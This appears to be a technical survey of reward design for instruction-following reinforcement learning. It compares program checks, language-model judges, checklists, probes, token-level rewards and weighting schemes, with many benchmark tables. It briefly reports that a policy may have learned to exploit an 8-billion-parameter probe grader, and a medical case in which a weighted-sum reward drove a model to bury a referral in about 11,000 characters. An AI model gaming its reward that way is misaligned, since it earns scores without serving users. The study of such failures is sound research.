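Programs can't judge tone, and language models often miscount words, so several methods use both. RLCF averages a program's verdict with the judge's on the same item. VerIF, the method of Peng and colleagues, instead gives each constraint to a single grader. Programs check length, format and keywords, and an open reasoning model, QwQ-32B, checks style and content. The reward is

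$$r = \frac{h + s}{2}$$

where $h$ is 1 if the response passes every program check and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is 1 if QwQ decides that it meets all the remaining constraints and 0 otherwise. For the sky instruction, programs would count the words and commas, and QwQ would decide whether the text suits a ten-year-old. A suitable explanation with one comma earns 0.5, and so does a suitable one with ten commas and 300 words.

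Each half of the reward is all-or-nothing, so a constraint matters more if few others share its half. VerInstruct, the training set for VerIF, has about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each, and 77.7% of the constraints are soft. That works out to about 4.8 soft constraints and 1.4 hard ones, so one hard constraint often counts for as much as all the soft ones together. (These figures count format as soft, while the paper's main text counts it as hard. Some format constraints, such as a required hierarchy, are difficult for a program to check.)

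Neither half directly rates how well the response answers the request. But a language model wrote the content constraints to describe an existing answer to that request, so a one-word response like "config" should usually fail them.

### Picking the better of two responses

The split between programs and language models as graders is based on a pilot on the reward-model benchmark by Peng and colleagues, in which a grader has to pick the response that follows the instruction better. The table shows accuracy in percent, separately for cases where the worse response broke only hard constraints and cases where it broke only soft ones.

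| Grader | Hard | Soft | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 60.6 | 13.2 | 48.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 31.5 | 48.1 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 19.7 | 45.3 | 28.6 |
| Programs and QwQ-32B | 61.3 | 48.1 | 58.1 |

Combining programs and language models as graders keeps the strengths of each. QwQ, a language model that reasons before answering, did worst on keywords and length, which programs can check exactly. It beat a model more than twice its size that doesn't reason first, mostly on hard constraints.

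Even QwQ's 48.1% on soft constraints is slightly worse than guessing, presumably because ties count as failures. In training, a tie is less harmful than a wrong choice, because it doesn't reinforce the worse response. These accuracies don't distinguish ties from wrong choices, so they may understate how useful the graders are.

### Training with both graders

Peng and colleagues used VerIF with GRPO to train two models that had only been finetuned, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Their benchmarks included Multi-IF, which tests checkable constraints over several turns and languages; SysBench, which tests compliance with system prompts; and CFBench, which covers a wide range of constraints in Chinese.

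| Benchmark | Tülu 3 SFT | With VerIF | Finished Tülu 3 | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | With VerIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval: prompt, strict | 68.4 | 84.5 | 79.7 | 59.9 | 75.6 |
| Multi-IF, third turn | 40.3 | 54.0 | 51.2 | 32.7 | 41.9 |
| SysBench | 33.2 | 54.7 | 48.9 | 16.9 | 26.5 |
| FollowBench: soft rate | 62.0 | 68.6 | 70.3 | 53.9 | 61.0 |
| CFBench | 63.0 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 66.0 | 68.0 |
| AlpacaEval: length-controlled | 7.9 | 22.0 | 39.9 | 16.6 | 15.5 |

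Both models improved on all five instruction-following benchmarks, even though VerInstruct contains only single-turn English prompts. The IFEval gains are probably a little inflated, because the researchers used IFEval to choose the best checkpoint. That checkpoint usually came within the first 200 steps, after at most 6,400 prompts. The finished Tülu 3 model needed about 271,000 DPO pairs plus its own reinforcement learning stage. The paper calls the VerIF model the better of the two, which is true on IFEval and SysBench but not on FollowBench or AlpacaEval.

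On AlpacaEval, Tülu 3 SFT gained 14.1 points and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost 1.1, a drop within sampling error. Peng and colleagues conclude that VerIF leaves general abilities intact, and their math and reading-comprehension scores mostly support this. On GSM8K, for example, Tülu gained 4.6 points and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gained 3.0.

However, Tülu 3 SFT already had a low win rate, so training could not have lowered it much. Rule-based training by Pyatkin and colleagues lowered the later DPO checkpoint's win rate to 21.3%, close to the 22.0% that the weaker SFT checkpoint reached after VerIF raised it. The two papers may have measured win rates differently, but testing whether VerIF avoids the loss would still require starting from a model that already does well on AlpacaEval.

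### Removing one grader

To find out how much each grader contributes, Peng and colleagues repeated the Tülu training with parts of the reward missing:

| Reward | IFEval: prompt, strict | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| VerIF | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| QwQ grades all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| QwQ grades soft constraints, hard ones ignored | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
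| Programs grade hard constraints, soft ones ignored | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| VerIF with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct instead of QwQ | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |

Removing the language model hurt performance most, leaving CFBench 4 points below its starting value. The programs mattered less than expected from the pilot. When QwQ graded everything, IFEval accuracy was only 2.8 points lower, or about 15 prompts, in a single run. QwQ's mistakes on length and keywords may partly cancel out over many responses, whereas the pilot counted every mistake.

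Training with programs as the only graders gave the lowest IFEval score of all the trained policies, which is surprising because programs also score IFEval. Peng and colleagues conclude that checking only hard constraints is a poor choice for instruction following. But the result mostly reflects VerInstruct, where ignoring 77.7% of the constraints left the policy little to learn from. Pyatkin and colleagues reached 92.2% on IFEval with programs alone, using prompts written for the purpose and a stronger starting checkpoint.

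Replacing QwQ with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge of soft constraints lowered the IFEval score by 7.6 points, even though the same programs still checked the hard constraints. Peng and colleagues suspect that judging all the soft constraints in one pass requires step-by-step reasoning. That explains the bad soft verdicts, but not why they hurt performance on hard constraints. The reason may be that the reward averages soft and hard verdicts. If the soft score $s$ is often wrong, it adds noise to every reward, and a response that passes all the program checks can tie with one that fails them.

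### How well language models judge single items

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures grading directly. Each of its 3,486 cases has an instruction, a response from one of nine open models and one checklist item, and the grader must decide whether the response meets the item. The items come from existing benchmarks, including InFoBench, ComplexBench and AdvancedIF, and people wrote or verified every item.

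Four language models produced the first labels, in stages:

1. Each model judged the whole checklist for a response at once. The researchers discarded items on which all four agreed.
2. Each model judged the remaining items one at a time, with a written rationale. Items on which they now agreed became the easy set.
3. For the rest, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the rationales and gave their own verdicts. Items on which these two agreed became the hard set, and the researchers discarded the others.

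Scores are balanced accuracy, the average of a grader's accuracy on items the response meets and its accuracy on items the response doesn't meet. A grader that always answers "yes" scores 50%.

| Grader | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.2 | – |
| QwQ-32B | 80.4 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7 | – |
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 56.0 |
| o3-mini | 87.2 | 70.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9 | 63.9 |
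| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0 |
| o3 | – | 84.8 |

GPT-4o, which many benchmarks use as their judge, is barely better than guessing on the hard set. These numbers shouldn't be read as error rates in training, though. Only about a sixth of the 20,685 source items remained after filtering, and most of the rest were presumably easy enough for all four models to agree on immediately. Newer models would probably also do better.

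The labeling also favors some graders and penalizes others. The four labeling models disagreed on every hard item, so between one and three of them were wrong each time, and their average accuracy on those items can't be much above 75%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the four, so its low score of 55.7% on the hard set is partly a result of how the researchers built the set. The score for o3 is biased upward because o3 helped decide the labels. The labels matched human verdicts in 85% of a sample of 160.

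Accuracy by type of item complicates the case for leaving counting to programs:

| Type of item | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric limits | 78.6 | 86.6 | 68.7 | 88.6 |
| Format and structure | 75.9 | 86.1 | 66.8 | 84.9 |
| Order of elements | 80.0 | 94.7 | 61.3 | 89.3 |
| Required content | 77.1 | 86.8 | 72.3 | 80.6 |
| Staying on topic | 72.9 | 83.5 | 72.9 | 78.4 |
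| Completing the task | 73.5 | 86.6 | 66.3 | 72.4 |
| Style and tone | 79.4 | 87.0 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| Keeping to a role | 71.1 | 81.6 | 72.0 | 77.6 |
| All items | 77.5 | 86.2 | 71.2 | 81.4 |

GPT-4o fits the pattern from the VerIF pilot. It scored best on style and poorly on counting and order. But o3-mini, a reasoning model, did best on order and numeric limits and worst on judging whether the response completed the task. A developer who grades with a good reasoning model therefore needs programs less for accuracy. Programs are still nearly free to run, and a correct one makes no counting errors. Three of the four graders scored below their own average on judging whether a response keeps to a role, and a program can't judge that either.

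Pan and colleagues also compared ways of asking, on a sample from both sets:

| Method | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole checklist, verdicts only | 61.0 | 63.4 |
| Whole checklist, with reasoning | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| One item per call, verdict only | 69.0 | 75.5 |
| One item per call, with reasoning | 77.4 | 82.2 |

Reasoning and separate calls each improve accuracy, but the benefit of separate calls is probably exaggerated. Four models, including GPT-4.1, produced the easy set's labels by judging one item at a time with reasoning, so that method has a built-in advantage there. On the hard set, with reasoning, separate calls improved accuracy by only about 4 points for GPT-4.1 and 5 for Qwen. VerIF's grader judges all soft constraints in one call, which this result suggests is less accurate but takes several times less compute.

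The choice of grader can also change a published score. Three judges' scores for the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responses to CFBench ranged from 55% to 80% when they graded whole checklists without reasoning. The range narrowed to 62% to 74% when they used reasoning and graded each checklist item in a separate call.

### Smaller graders

QwQ's long reasoning makes it slow. In the Tülu run, grading a batch of 512 responses took about 180 seconds on eight H800 GPUs, or roughly 80% of each training step. Peng and colleagues therefore finetuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 130,000 of QwQ's step-by-step verdicts. The resulting model, IF-Verifier-7B, grades a batch in 120 seconds on one GPU, which is a twelfth of the GPU time.

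| Grader for soft constraints | IFEval: prompt, strict | Multi-IF, third turn | SysBench | FollowBench: soft rate | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 84.5 | 54.0 | 54.7 | 68.6 | 72.0 |
| IF-Verifier-7B | 80.0 | 52.7 | 49.5 | 68.8 | 70.0 |
| The same 7B model before finetuning | 77.1 | 49.0 | 42.7 | 62.0 | 72.0 |

The paper calls the finetuned grader competitive with QwQ. That is fair for FollowBench and Multi-IF, but the policy trained with it scored about 5 points lower on SysBench and 4.5 lower on IFEval. Without finetuning, the small grader did not improve the policy's FollowBench score over its starting 62.0%. Qwen3-8B's score on RubricEval suggests that a newer small model might replace QwQ without special training, though none of these papers reports trying it in VerIF.

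Even smaller models can grade if researchers don't rely on the text the models write. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of getting a verdict from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The first has the model write "yes" or "no", and the second compares the probabilities it assigns to those two words. The third uses a probe, a linear classifier that predicts the verdict from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. The researchers train the probe on GPT-4o's verdicts and leave the language model unchanged.

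On checklists for science questions, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's written verdicts had a macro-F1 of 0.443 when measured against GPT-4o's (macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for met and unmet items). A probe on the same model reached 0.835. The written verdicts accepted an item that GPT-4o rejected in 33.7% of all decisions and did the reverse in only 4.2%. For example, one item required an explanation of how fusion turns mass into energy, and the small model accepted a response that only named fusion as the process that powers stars.

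Xie and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on science questions, using different graders, and had GPT-4o score the results:

| Grader | Policy's checklist score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.232 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.506 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.594 |

The policy trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe did better than the one trained with the 8-billion-parameter model's written verdicts, but the evaluation has only 100 prompts and the confidence intervals overlap, so it is safer to conclude that the two policies are similar. The probe used 2.3 hours of grading time, compared with 25 for the written verdicts. The whole run shortened only from 11.2 hours to 8.9, because grading calls run in parallel and the policy still has to write its responses. GPT-4o's labels for training the probe cost about $2.43.

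Larger probes were more accurate on fixed responses but trained worse policies. In eight groups of responses saved from the end of the run, the 8-billion-parameter probe gave nearly the same reward to every response in a group, which gave GRPO little training signal. Those rewards were also close to the maximum while GPT-4o's score was only 0.506, so the policy may have learned to exploit the probe.

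This experiment doesn't test instruction following, and Xie and colleagues caution that a new domain may require new labels. The small probe's macro-F1 fell to 0.741 when they added responses from two other model families. A probe could also become less accurate during training, because the policy's responses keep changing. A probe also learns its teacher's mistakes, and GPT-4o is a questionable teacher for length and format constraints because it had trouble with counting and order on RubricEval.

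### A judge with checklists and Python

A language model can also run programs itself while it grades. Chen and colleagues tested this in training with Tülu 3 SFT as the policy, prompts from VerInstruct and Qwen3.5-27B as the judge. The judge compared each new response with a fixed one from the untrained policy. A win earned a reward of 1, a loss 0 and an unresolved comparison 0.5. The runs differed in what the judge had to work with:

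| Judge | IFEval: prompt, loose | IFBench: prompt, loose | AdvancedIF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.3 | 21.8 | 17.0 | 37.0 |
| Plain judge | 75.8 | 24.8 | 21.4 | 40.7 |
| With Python | 81.0 | 25.5 | 22.8 | 43.1 |
| Skill-RM with checklist | 82.8 | 26.5 | 25.1 | 44.8 |
| Skill-RM with checklist, checking code in the prompt | 84.7 | 26.2 | 26.0 | 45.6 |
| Skill-RM with checklist, checking code on request | 82.1 | 27.2 | 23.9 | 44.4 |

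Giving the judge Python alone raised the trained policy's IFEval score by 5.2 points, or about 28 prompts, over the plain judge. Adding Skill-RM's checklist procedure helped most on AdvancedIF, whose items often can't be checked by a program. The last three rows are too close to rank from single runs, and all the trained policies' IFBench scores lie within 2.4 points, or about seven prompts. Python didn't help the same judge on general reward-model benchmarks, where its average went from 83.9 to 83.6. Python seems to help mainly when instructions contain something to count or match.

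Skill-RM also improved the judge's rankings on IF-RewardBench, a 2026 benchmark by Wen and colleagues for graders of instruction following. The benchmark scores rankings by Kendall correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.411 alone and 0.524 with Skill-RM. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge in RLCF, scored 0.048 when it assessed responses as a whole, which fits its poor record as a single-score judge.

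In their main run, Chen and colleagues replaced the comparison with a score for each response, based on the share of constraints it met. The resulting policy scored 84.8% on IFEval, 27.6% on IFBench and 25.4% on AdvancedIF. In their tests, the released VerIF model scored 83.7%, 27.6% and 22.8%. This is weak evidence that Skill-RM is the better reward, because its judge is also a newer model. The measurements are also uncertain, since VerIF's own paper reports 87.1% for the same IFEval score, and that discrepancy is larger than the difference between the methods. Skill-RM's judge occupied 16 A800 GPUs during this run, twice as many as the training itself used.

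## Item-by-item scoring against a single verdict

Grading a checklist one item at a time takes more calls than giving the whole response a single verdict, so it is only worthwhile if it produces a better training signal. In *Soft-SVeRL*, published in May 2026, researchers at the AI company Cohere worked out when it does. They tested the answer with Soft-RLVR, a method that rewards the share of checklist items a grader accepts.

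### Strict success and partial credit

Cohere's summary of *Soft-SVeRL* gives the example of a user who wants two mystery books in a numbered list, with an author and a reason for each, ending with "Happy reading!" A response that leaves out the authors meets four of the five requirements and earns 0.8, although it doesn't do what the user asked.

Let $Y_k$ be 1 if a response really meets the $k$-th of $K$ items and 0 otherwise. Strict success $S$, partial credit $\bar{S}$ and the gap $\Delta$ between them are

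$$S = \prod_{k=1}^{K} Y_k, \qquad \bar{S} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Y_k, \qquad \Delta = \bar{S} - S$$

The gap is zero if the response meets all the items or none. It is largest when the response misses only one item, at $(K-1)/K$, or 0.8 for the book list without authors. The Cohere researchers take strict success as the ideal reward, so by their standard partial credit gives the wrong reward to every partly correct response, even if the grader makes no mistakes. But partial credit also reduces the effect of the mistakes the grader does make.

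### Why averaging helps, and when it doesn't

A yes/no verdict that comes out "yes" with probability $\mu$ has a variance of $\mu(1-\mu)$, which is at most 1/4. If the grader's errors on different items are independent, the average of $K$ verdicts has a variance of

$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mu_k(1-\mu_k) \le \frac{1}{4K}$$

With five items this is at most 0.05, because a wrong "yes" on one item often cancels a wrong "no" on another.

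Errors that go in the same direction don't cancel. If each verdict has variance $v$ and every pair of verdicts has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{v}{K}\left(1 + (K-1)\rho\right)$$

If the verdicts on five items have a correlation of 0.39, averaging them leaves 51% of the variance of a single verdict, compared with 20% if they were independent. The average is therefore about as reliable as the average of two independent verdicts. Adding more items with the same correlation cannot bring the variance below 39%. The 0.39 figure comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which found that a panel of nine language-model judges was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. It is only an illustration here, because the paper studied different judges answering the same questions, not one judge grading several items.

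A single grader could make correlated errors through a halo effect, in which a good overall impression of a response raises its scores on unrelated items. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges grade one criterion per call mainly to avoid this. Separate calls may not remove the effect completely, since the grader still reads the whole response each time. In essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured halo as the leftover correlation between scores for different traits of the same essay. This correlation was 0.19 for the median language-model judge on one set of essays and 0.37 on another, while human raters ranged from 0.36 to 0.59. The paper treats the comparison with humans as unresolved because the values depend heavily on the calibration.

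### The condition for failed responses

The policy update for a response is its reward minus a baseline, multiplied by the direction in weight space that makes the response more likely. Choosing between a checklist and a single verdict changes only the reward, so comparing each reward's expected squared difference from strict success is enough to tell which gives an update closer to the ideal.

A grader's sensitivity is the share of correct cases that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of incorrect cases that it rejects. The single verdict has sensitivity $p$ and specificity $q$, and the item verdicts have sensitivity $p'$ and specificity $q'$.

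For a response that fails the instruction, the ideal reward is 0. A single verdict wrongly gives it 1 with probability $1-q$, so its expected squared error is $1-q$. The checklist's average reward is $1-q'+\alpha'\Delta$, where $\alpha' = p'+q'-1$. The theorem in *Soft-SVeRL* states that the checklist's update is at least as close to the ideal if

$$\left(1-q'+\alpha'\Delta\right)^2 + \frac{1}{4K} \le 1-q$$

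The squared term is the error that remains however many verdicts the researchers average, and it grows with the gap. The other term is the upper limit on the noise.

Suppose the item verdicts have a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.9, the checklist has five items, and the single verdict has a specificity of 0.7. Then $\alpha'$ is 0.85 and the right side is 0.3. If the response meets one item, the gap is 0.2 and the left side is $(0.1 + 0.17)^2 + 0.05$, or about 0.12, so the condition holds. If it meets four items, the left side is $(0.1 + 0.68)^2 + 0.05$, or about 0.66, and the condition fails.

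| Items met, out of 5 | Average checklist reward | Left side of the condition | Checklist's actual squared error | Single verdict's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the actual noise is usually smaller than its upper limit. If the single verdict's specificity were 0.6, the right side would be 0.4. A response that meets three items would then fail the condition, with a left side of 0.42, even though the checklist's actual error, 0.39, is smaller than the verdict's. For the near miss in the example, the checklist really is worse, because its squared term alone is 0.61 and a longer checklist can't reduce that.

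When a response meets every item, the gap is zero, and the checklist does at least as well as a single verdict if its per-item sensitivity $p'$ is at least the verdict's sensitivity $p$. If both are 0.95, the expected squared error is 0.05 for a single verdict and 0.012 for a five-item checklist.

These results assume that a grader has the same error rates on every response, but real graders tend to get certain responses wrong repeatedly. The theorem also measures how closely an update matches strict success, not how fast the policy learns. When every response in a GRPO group fails, the partial credit that the theorem counts as an error may be the only learning signal.

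Near misses may also do less harm under GRPO than the table suggests. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so when some responses meet all five items and the rest meet four, the size of the gap between the two rewards does not affect the advantages. If the verdicts are accurate, partial credit and an all-or-nothing reward then give the same advantages. They differ only in groups with at least three levels of success, or in groups where no response meets all five items.

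### Training Command R7B

The researchers started with Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, further finetuned on math and code. They trained it with GRPO on 56,339 prompts whose constraints all belong to IFEval's 25 types. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists, and gpt-oss-20b or gpt-oss-120b, two open models from OpenAI, gave one verdict per item. The researchers did not use the rule-based checks to reward the policy, only for evaluation and for a comparison run.

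| Reward | IFEval, 20B grader | IFEval, 120B grader |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9 | 73.9 |
| Checklist | 84.2 | 85.0 |
| Single verdict | 80.8 | 85.6 |
| Rule-based checks (no language-model grader) | 88.9 | 88.9 |

The checklist scored 3.4 points higher than the single verdict with the smaller grader and 0.6 points lower with the larger one. If these are prompt-level scores, the differences are about 18 and 3 prompts out of 541. The 3-prompt difference is well within the noise, and the 18-prompt difference is only about two standard errors. Each score is also the best from several learning rates. Still, the pattern fits the prediction from the analysis that a checklist helps most when single verdicts are unreliable. A developer with a strong judge may get the same IFEval score with one call per response.

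The single verdicts were unreliable when compared with rule-based checks on the untrained policy's responses. The 20-billion-parameter grader accepted only 47.7% of fully correct responses when giving a single verdict, but 87.3% of the constraints that responses met when scoring item by item. For the 120-billion-parameter grader, the figures were 55.2% and 86.0%. Specificity was about 0.66 to 0.72 for both graders under both methods, well below the 0.9 in the example above.

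Sensitivity is low partly because a judge of the whole response may also reject it for its content, which the programs don't check. In the paper's example, a user asks for two science fiction books and the response lists *1984* and *Brave New World*. A judge might reject this response because people often classify both books as political fiction. The disagreement counts as an error by the programs, but their verdict could still be useful in training.

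The researchers report that the bias from partial credit was small enough in 81.5% of these samples, presumably the responses that met all of their constraints or none. At the measured rates, the bias would be too large even for a response that met one constraint out of ten. The policy improved anyway, so failing this condition is a poor reason to reject a checklist.

### The grader and the checklist both matter

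With the untrained policy as a fixed grader and the same DeepSeek-R1 checklists, IFEval accuracy stayed at 73.8%. Splitting an instruction into items therefore doesn't make a weak grader useful. (A variant in which the policy grades itself while it trains has problems of its own.)

The researchers also varied the source of the checklists and measured IFEval after 200 steps instead of 500:

| Checklist | 20B grader | 120B grader |
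|---|---|---|
| Written by the untrained policy | 75.1 | 81.0 |
| Written by DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| The prompt's true constraints | 85.9 | 86.6 |

Rule-based checks reached 87.2% at the same point. With the smaller grader, replacing the policy's own checklists with DeepSeek-R1's added 7.3 points. Switching to the larger grader while keeping DeepSeek-R1's checklists added another 1.6. When given the true constraints, the 20-billion-parameter grader came within 1.3 points of the rule-based checks, even though it had accepted more than a quarter of unmet constraints in the earlier test. In this setting, improving the checklist probably helps more than using a larger grader.

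Reinforcement learning also worked better than imitation. Finetuning the policy on gpt-oss-120b's responses raised its IFEval score to 81.9% but lowered its score on MATH500, a math benchmark, from 87.6% to 83.6%. Reinforcement learning with the 20-billion-parameter grader raised the MATH500 score to 89.6%.

All of this evidence comes from one starting model and the types of constraints it was trained on. *ARES* (2026) made a similar comparison on other tasks, including medical questions, with the same data and GRPO settings for each reward. Policies averaged 49.5 with a whole-response judge, 51.8 with fixed criteria such as accuracy and clarity, and 52.7 with criteria written for each question. Fixed criteria were enough to produce most of the improvement, which is encouraging for developers who can't write a checklist for every prompt.

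### All-or-nothing rewards from item verdicts

Item-by-item verdicts can also produce an all-or-nothing reward instead of partial credit. At the invented rates above, a response that meets four of five items would wrongly earn 1 only if the grader accepted every item, including the unmet one. If errors are independent, the probability of this is $0.95^4 \times 0.1$, or about 8%. The expected squared error is then 0.08, compared with 0.62 for partial credit and 0.30 for the single verdict.

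An all-or-nothing reward can reject correct responses, because one grading error is enough to fail them. If the grader judges each item correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, a response that meets all five items passes with probability $0.95^5$, or 77%. With 19 items, the median in Mehta and colleagues' expert checklists, it would pass 38% of the time. Partial credit therefore looks better for long checklists and for policies that rarely succeed completely, while an all-or-nothing reward suits short checklists and strong policies.

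In *AdvancedIF* (2025), He and colleagues trained Llama 4 Maverick, a large Meta model, with three different rewards. Before this training, the model satisfied every checklist item for 51.4% of the benchmark's prompts. An all-or-nothing reward raised this to 58.1%, partial credit to 53.6%, and an equal mixture of the two to 55.7%. They suggest that the strict reward makes the model attend to the whole checklist and that partial credit may add noise. The benchmark also uses all-or-nothing scoring, which favors the all-or-nothing reward.

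*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) repeats the comparison on three smaller policies, with programs grading the hard constraints and DeepSeek-V3 grading the soft ones. The table shows the share of prompts for which the response met every constraint. The last two columns show results when training also rewards individual tokens.

| Policy and benchmark | Before | Partial credit | All-or-nothing | Partial credit with tokens | All-or-nothing with tokens |
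|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct: IFEval | 83.4 | 84.3 | 83.0 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct: IFBench | 31.0 | 32.3 | 33.0 | 34.0 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct: AdvancedIF | 44.3 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: IFEval | 69.7 | 78.6 | 79.7 | 81.2 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: IFBench | 25.9 | 28.2 | 32.0 | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: AdvancedIF | 29.5 | 30.9 | 32.1 | 33.7 | 32.5 |
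| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct: IFEval | 70.6 | 68.2 | 76.2 | 74.5 | 79.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct: IFBench | 21.8 | 23.8 | 24.2 | 25.5 | 26.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct: AdvancedIF | 33.4 | 36.3 | 35.3 | 37.6 | 38.0 |

The all-or-nothing reward beat partial credit in seven of nine comparisons without the token reward. Partial credit had no real advantage even on the share of AdvancedIF items met, where the two rewards differed by at most 0.4 points for every policy. But many of the differences are small, and the largest, on IFEval with Llama, comes from a partial-credit run that became unstable. Its accuracy on training prompts dropped sharply while the policy drifted quickly from its starting point.

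### Weights and required items

In a weighted sum like RLCF's, an item's influence depends on both its weight and how differently the judge scores responses that meet it and responses that don't. Suppose a judge gives an average of 90 to responses without commas and 70 to responses with them, but 90 to good explanations and 20 to bad ones. If the comma item has a weight of 100 and the explanation item has a weight of 75, avoiding commas adds $100 \times 20 = 2{,}000$ to the weighted sum, less than half the $75 \times 70 = 5{,}250$ that a good explanation adds.

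Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* by using true labels to rescale each item's scores so that all items had the same influence, but the rankings got worse. On one dataset, with Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of response groups in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. This happened partly because rescaling an item with a small difference also enlarges its random errors.

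Converting the judge's graded scores to yes/no verdicts hurt the rankings far more, leaving only 31.4% of groups in the right order. Yes/no verdicts produce many ties, and a tie between a better and a worse response counts as an error. This favors keeping graded scores where the judge provides them. Fan and colleagues recommend limiting each item's score to the range between the typical low and high scores in the current group, so that a single extreme score can't decide the ranking. They report that this gave the best rankings of the methods they compared.

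*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how much harm a weighted sum can do in medicine when easy items make up for a missed important one. Training Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum raised its score on the kind of criteria used in training from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

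The paper then tested two other ways of combining the same criteria. Sorting them into groups, and counting a group only if all its criteria hold, recovered a third of the loss. Having the judge read the whole list and give one score recovered nearly 40%. So a single score isn't always weaker, at least when the judge can see the checklist. The paper's full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group and adds a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care. It reached 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still well below the untrained model.

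A simpler remedy is to make some items mandatory. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the weighted sum to zero if the response fails any essential item or only partly satisfies two or more of them. For the sky instruction, a developer could mark the explanation as essential and give partial credit for the rest. A response like "config" would then score zero, however many constraints it met.

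### Rewards for individual tokens

GRPO gives each response a single advantage, so one misplaced comma can count against a whole explanation. Partial credit also can't distinguish between two responses that each miss a different item. *Rubrics to Tokens* addresses both problems by estimating which tokens led to each verdict.

A second model, with 3 or 4 billion parameters, reads the prompt, one constraint and the response, and predicts the probability $p_t$ that token $t$ is relevant to the constraint. To train it, the researchers had a strong language model mark the relevant passages in responses. They also needed responses that broke a constraint, so they either had a language model make minimal edits to good responses or generated responses from prompts that left the constraint out.

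During reinforcement learning, token $t$ gets $+p_t$ if the response meets the constraint and $-p_t$ if it doesn't. The method standardizes these values within the response, as GRPO does with rewards within a group, and averages the results over all constraints. The combined advantage is

$$A_t = A_{\text{response}} + 0.5\,A_{\text{token},t}$$

where $A_{\text{response}}$ is the usual GRPO advantage.

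Suppose a 100-token answer to the sky instruction contains one comma, with relevance 1 for the comma and 0 for the rest. The comma's token value is −1 and the others are 0, which standardize to about −9.95 and +0.10. Averaging over three constraints and halving gives a contribution from this constraint of −1.66 for the comma and +0.02 for every other token. If the response's own advantage is −0.58 and we ignore the other two constraints, the comma ends up at −2.24 and the rest at −0.56. The update now penalizes the comma most, but it still makes the rest of the explanation less likely.

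A token-level signal works best when a response breaks a rule at a particular place. If the constraint is to write everything in capitals, every token is relevant. If a required opening phrase is missing, no token is clearly the cause, and in the paper's example of this, relevance is low across the whole response. Exactly equal relevance values provide no token-level signal, but standardizing nearly equal values can magnify meaningless differences.

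Even so, the token reward improved the result in all 18 comparisons in the table above, by between 0.2 and 6.3 points. It also kept the Llama run with partial credit stable. The relevance scores seem to matter, because Qwen3-4B's IFEval accuracy was 70.4% with random scores, compared with 83.0% with the all-or-nothing reward alone. The gains are consistent and the additional model increased GPU time by 8.5%, so this is one of the more promising changes to the reward, although many of the single-run differences are small. The paper's main tests also don't measure whether the answers stay useful.

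### Item response theory

Educational testing offers another way to combine verdicts. Exam designers know that a correct answer to a hard question reveals something different about a student than a correct answer to an easy one. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, apply the same idea to checklists. They assume that each response has a hidden quality $z$, and that it passes item $j$ with probability

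$$P_j = \Phi\left(a_j (z - b_j)\right)$$

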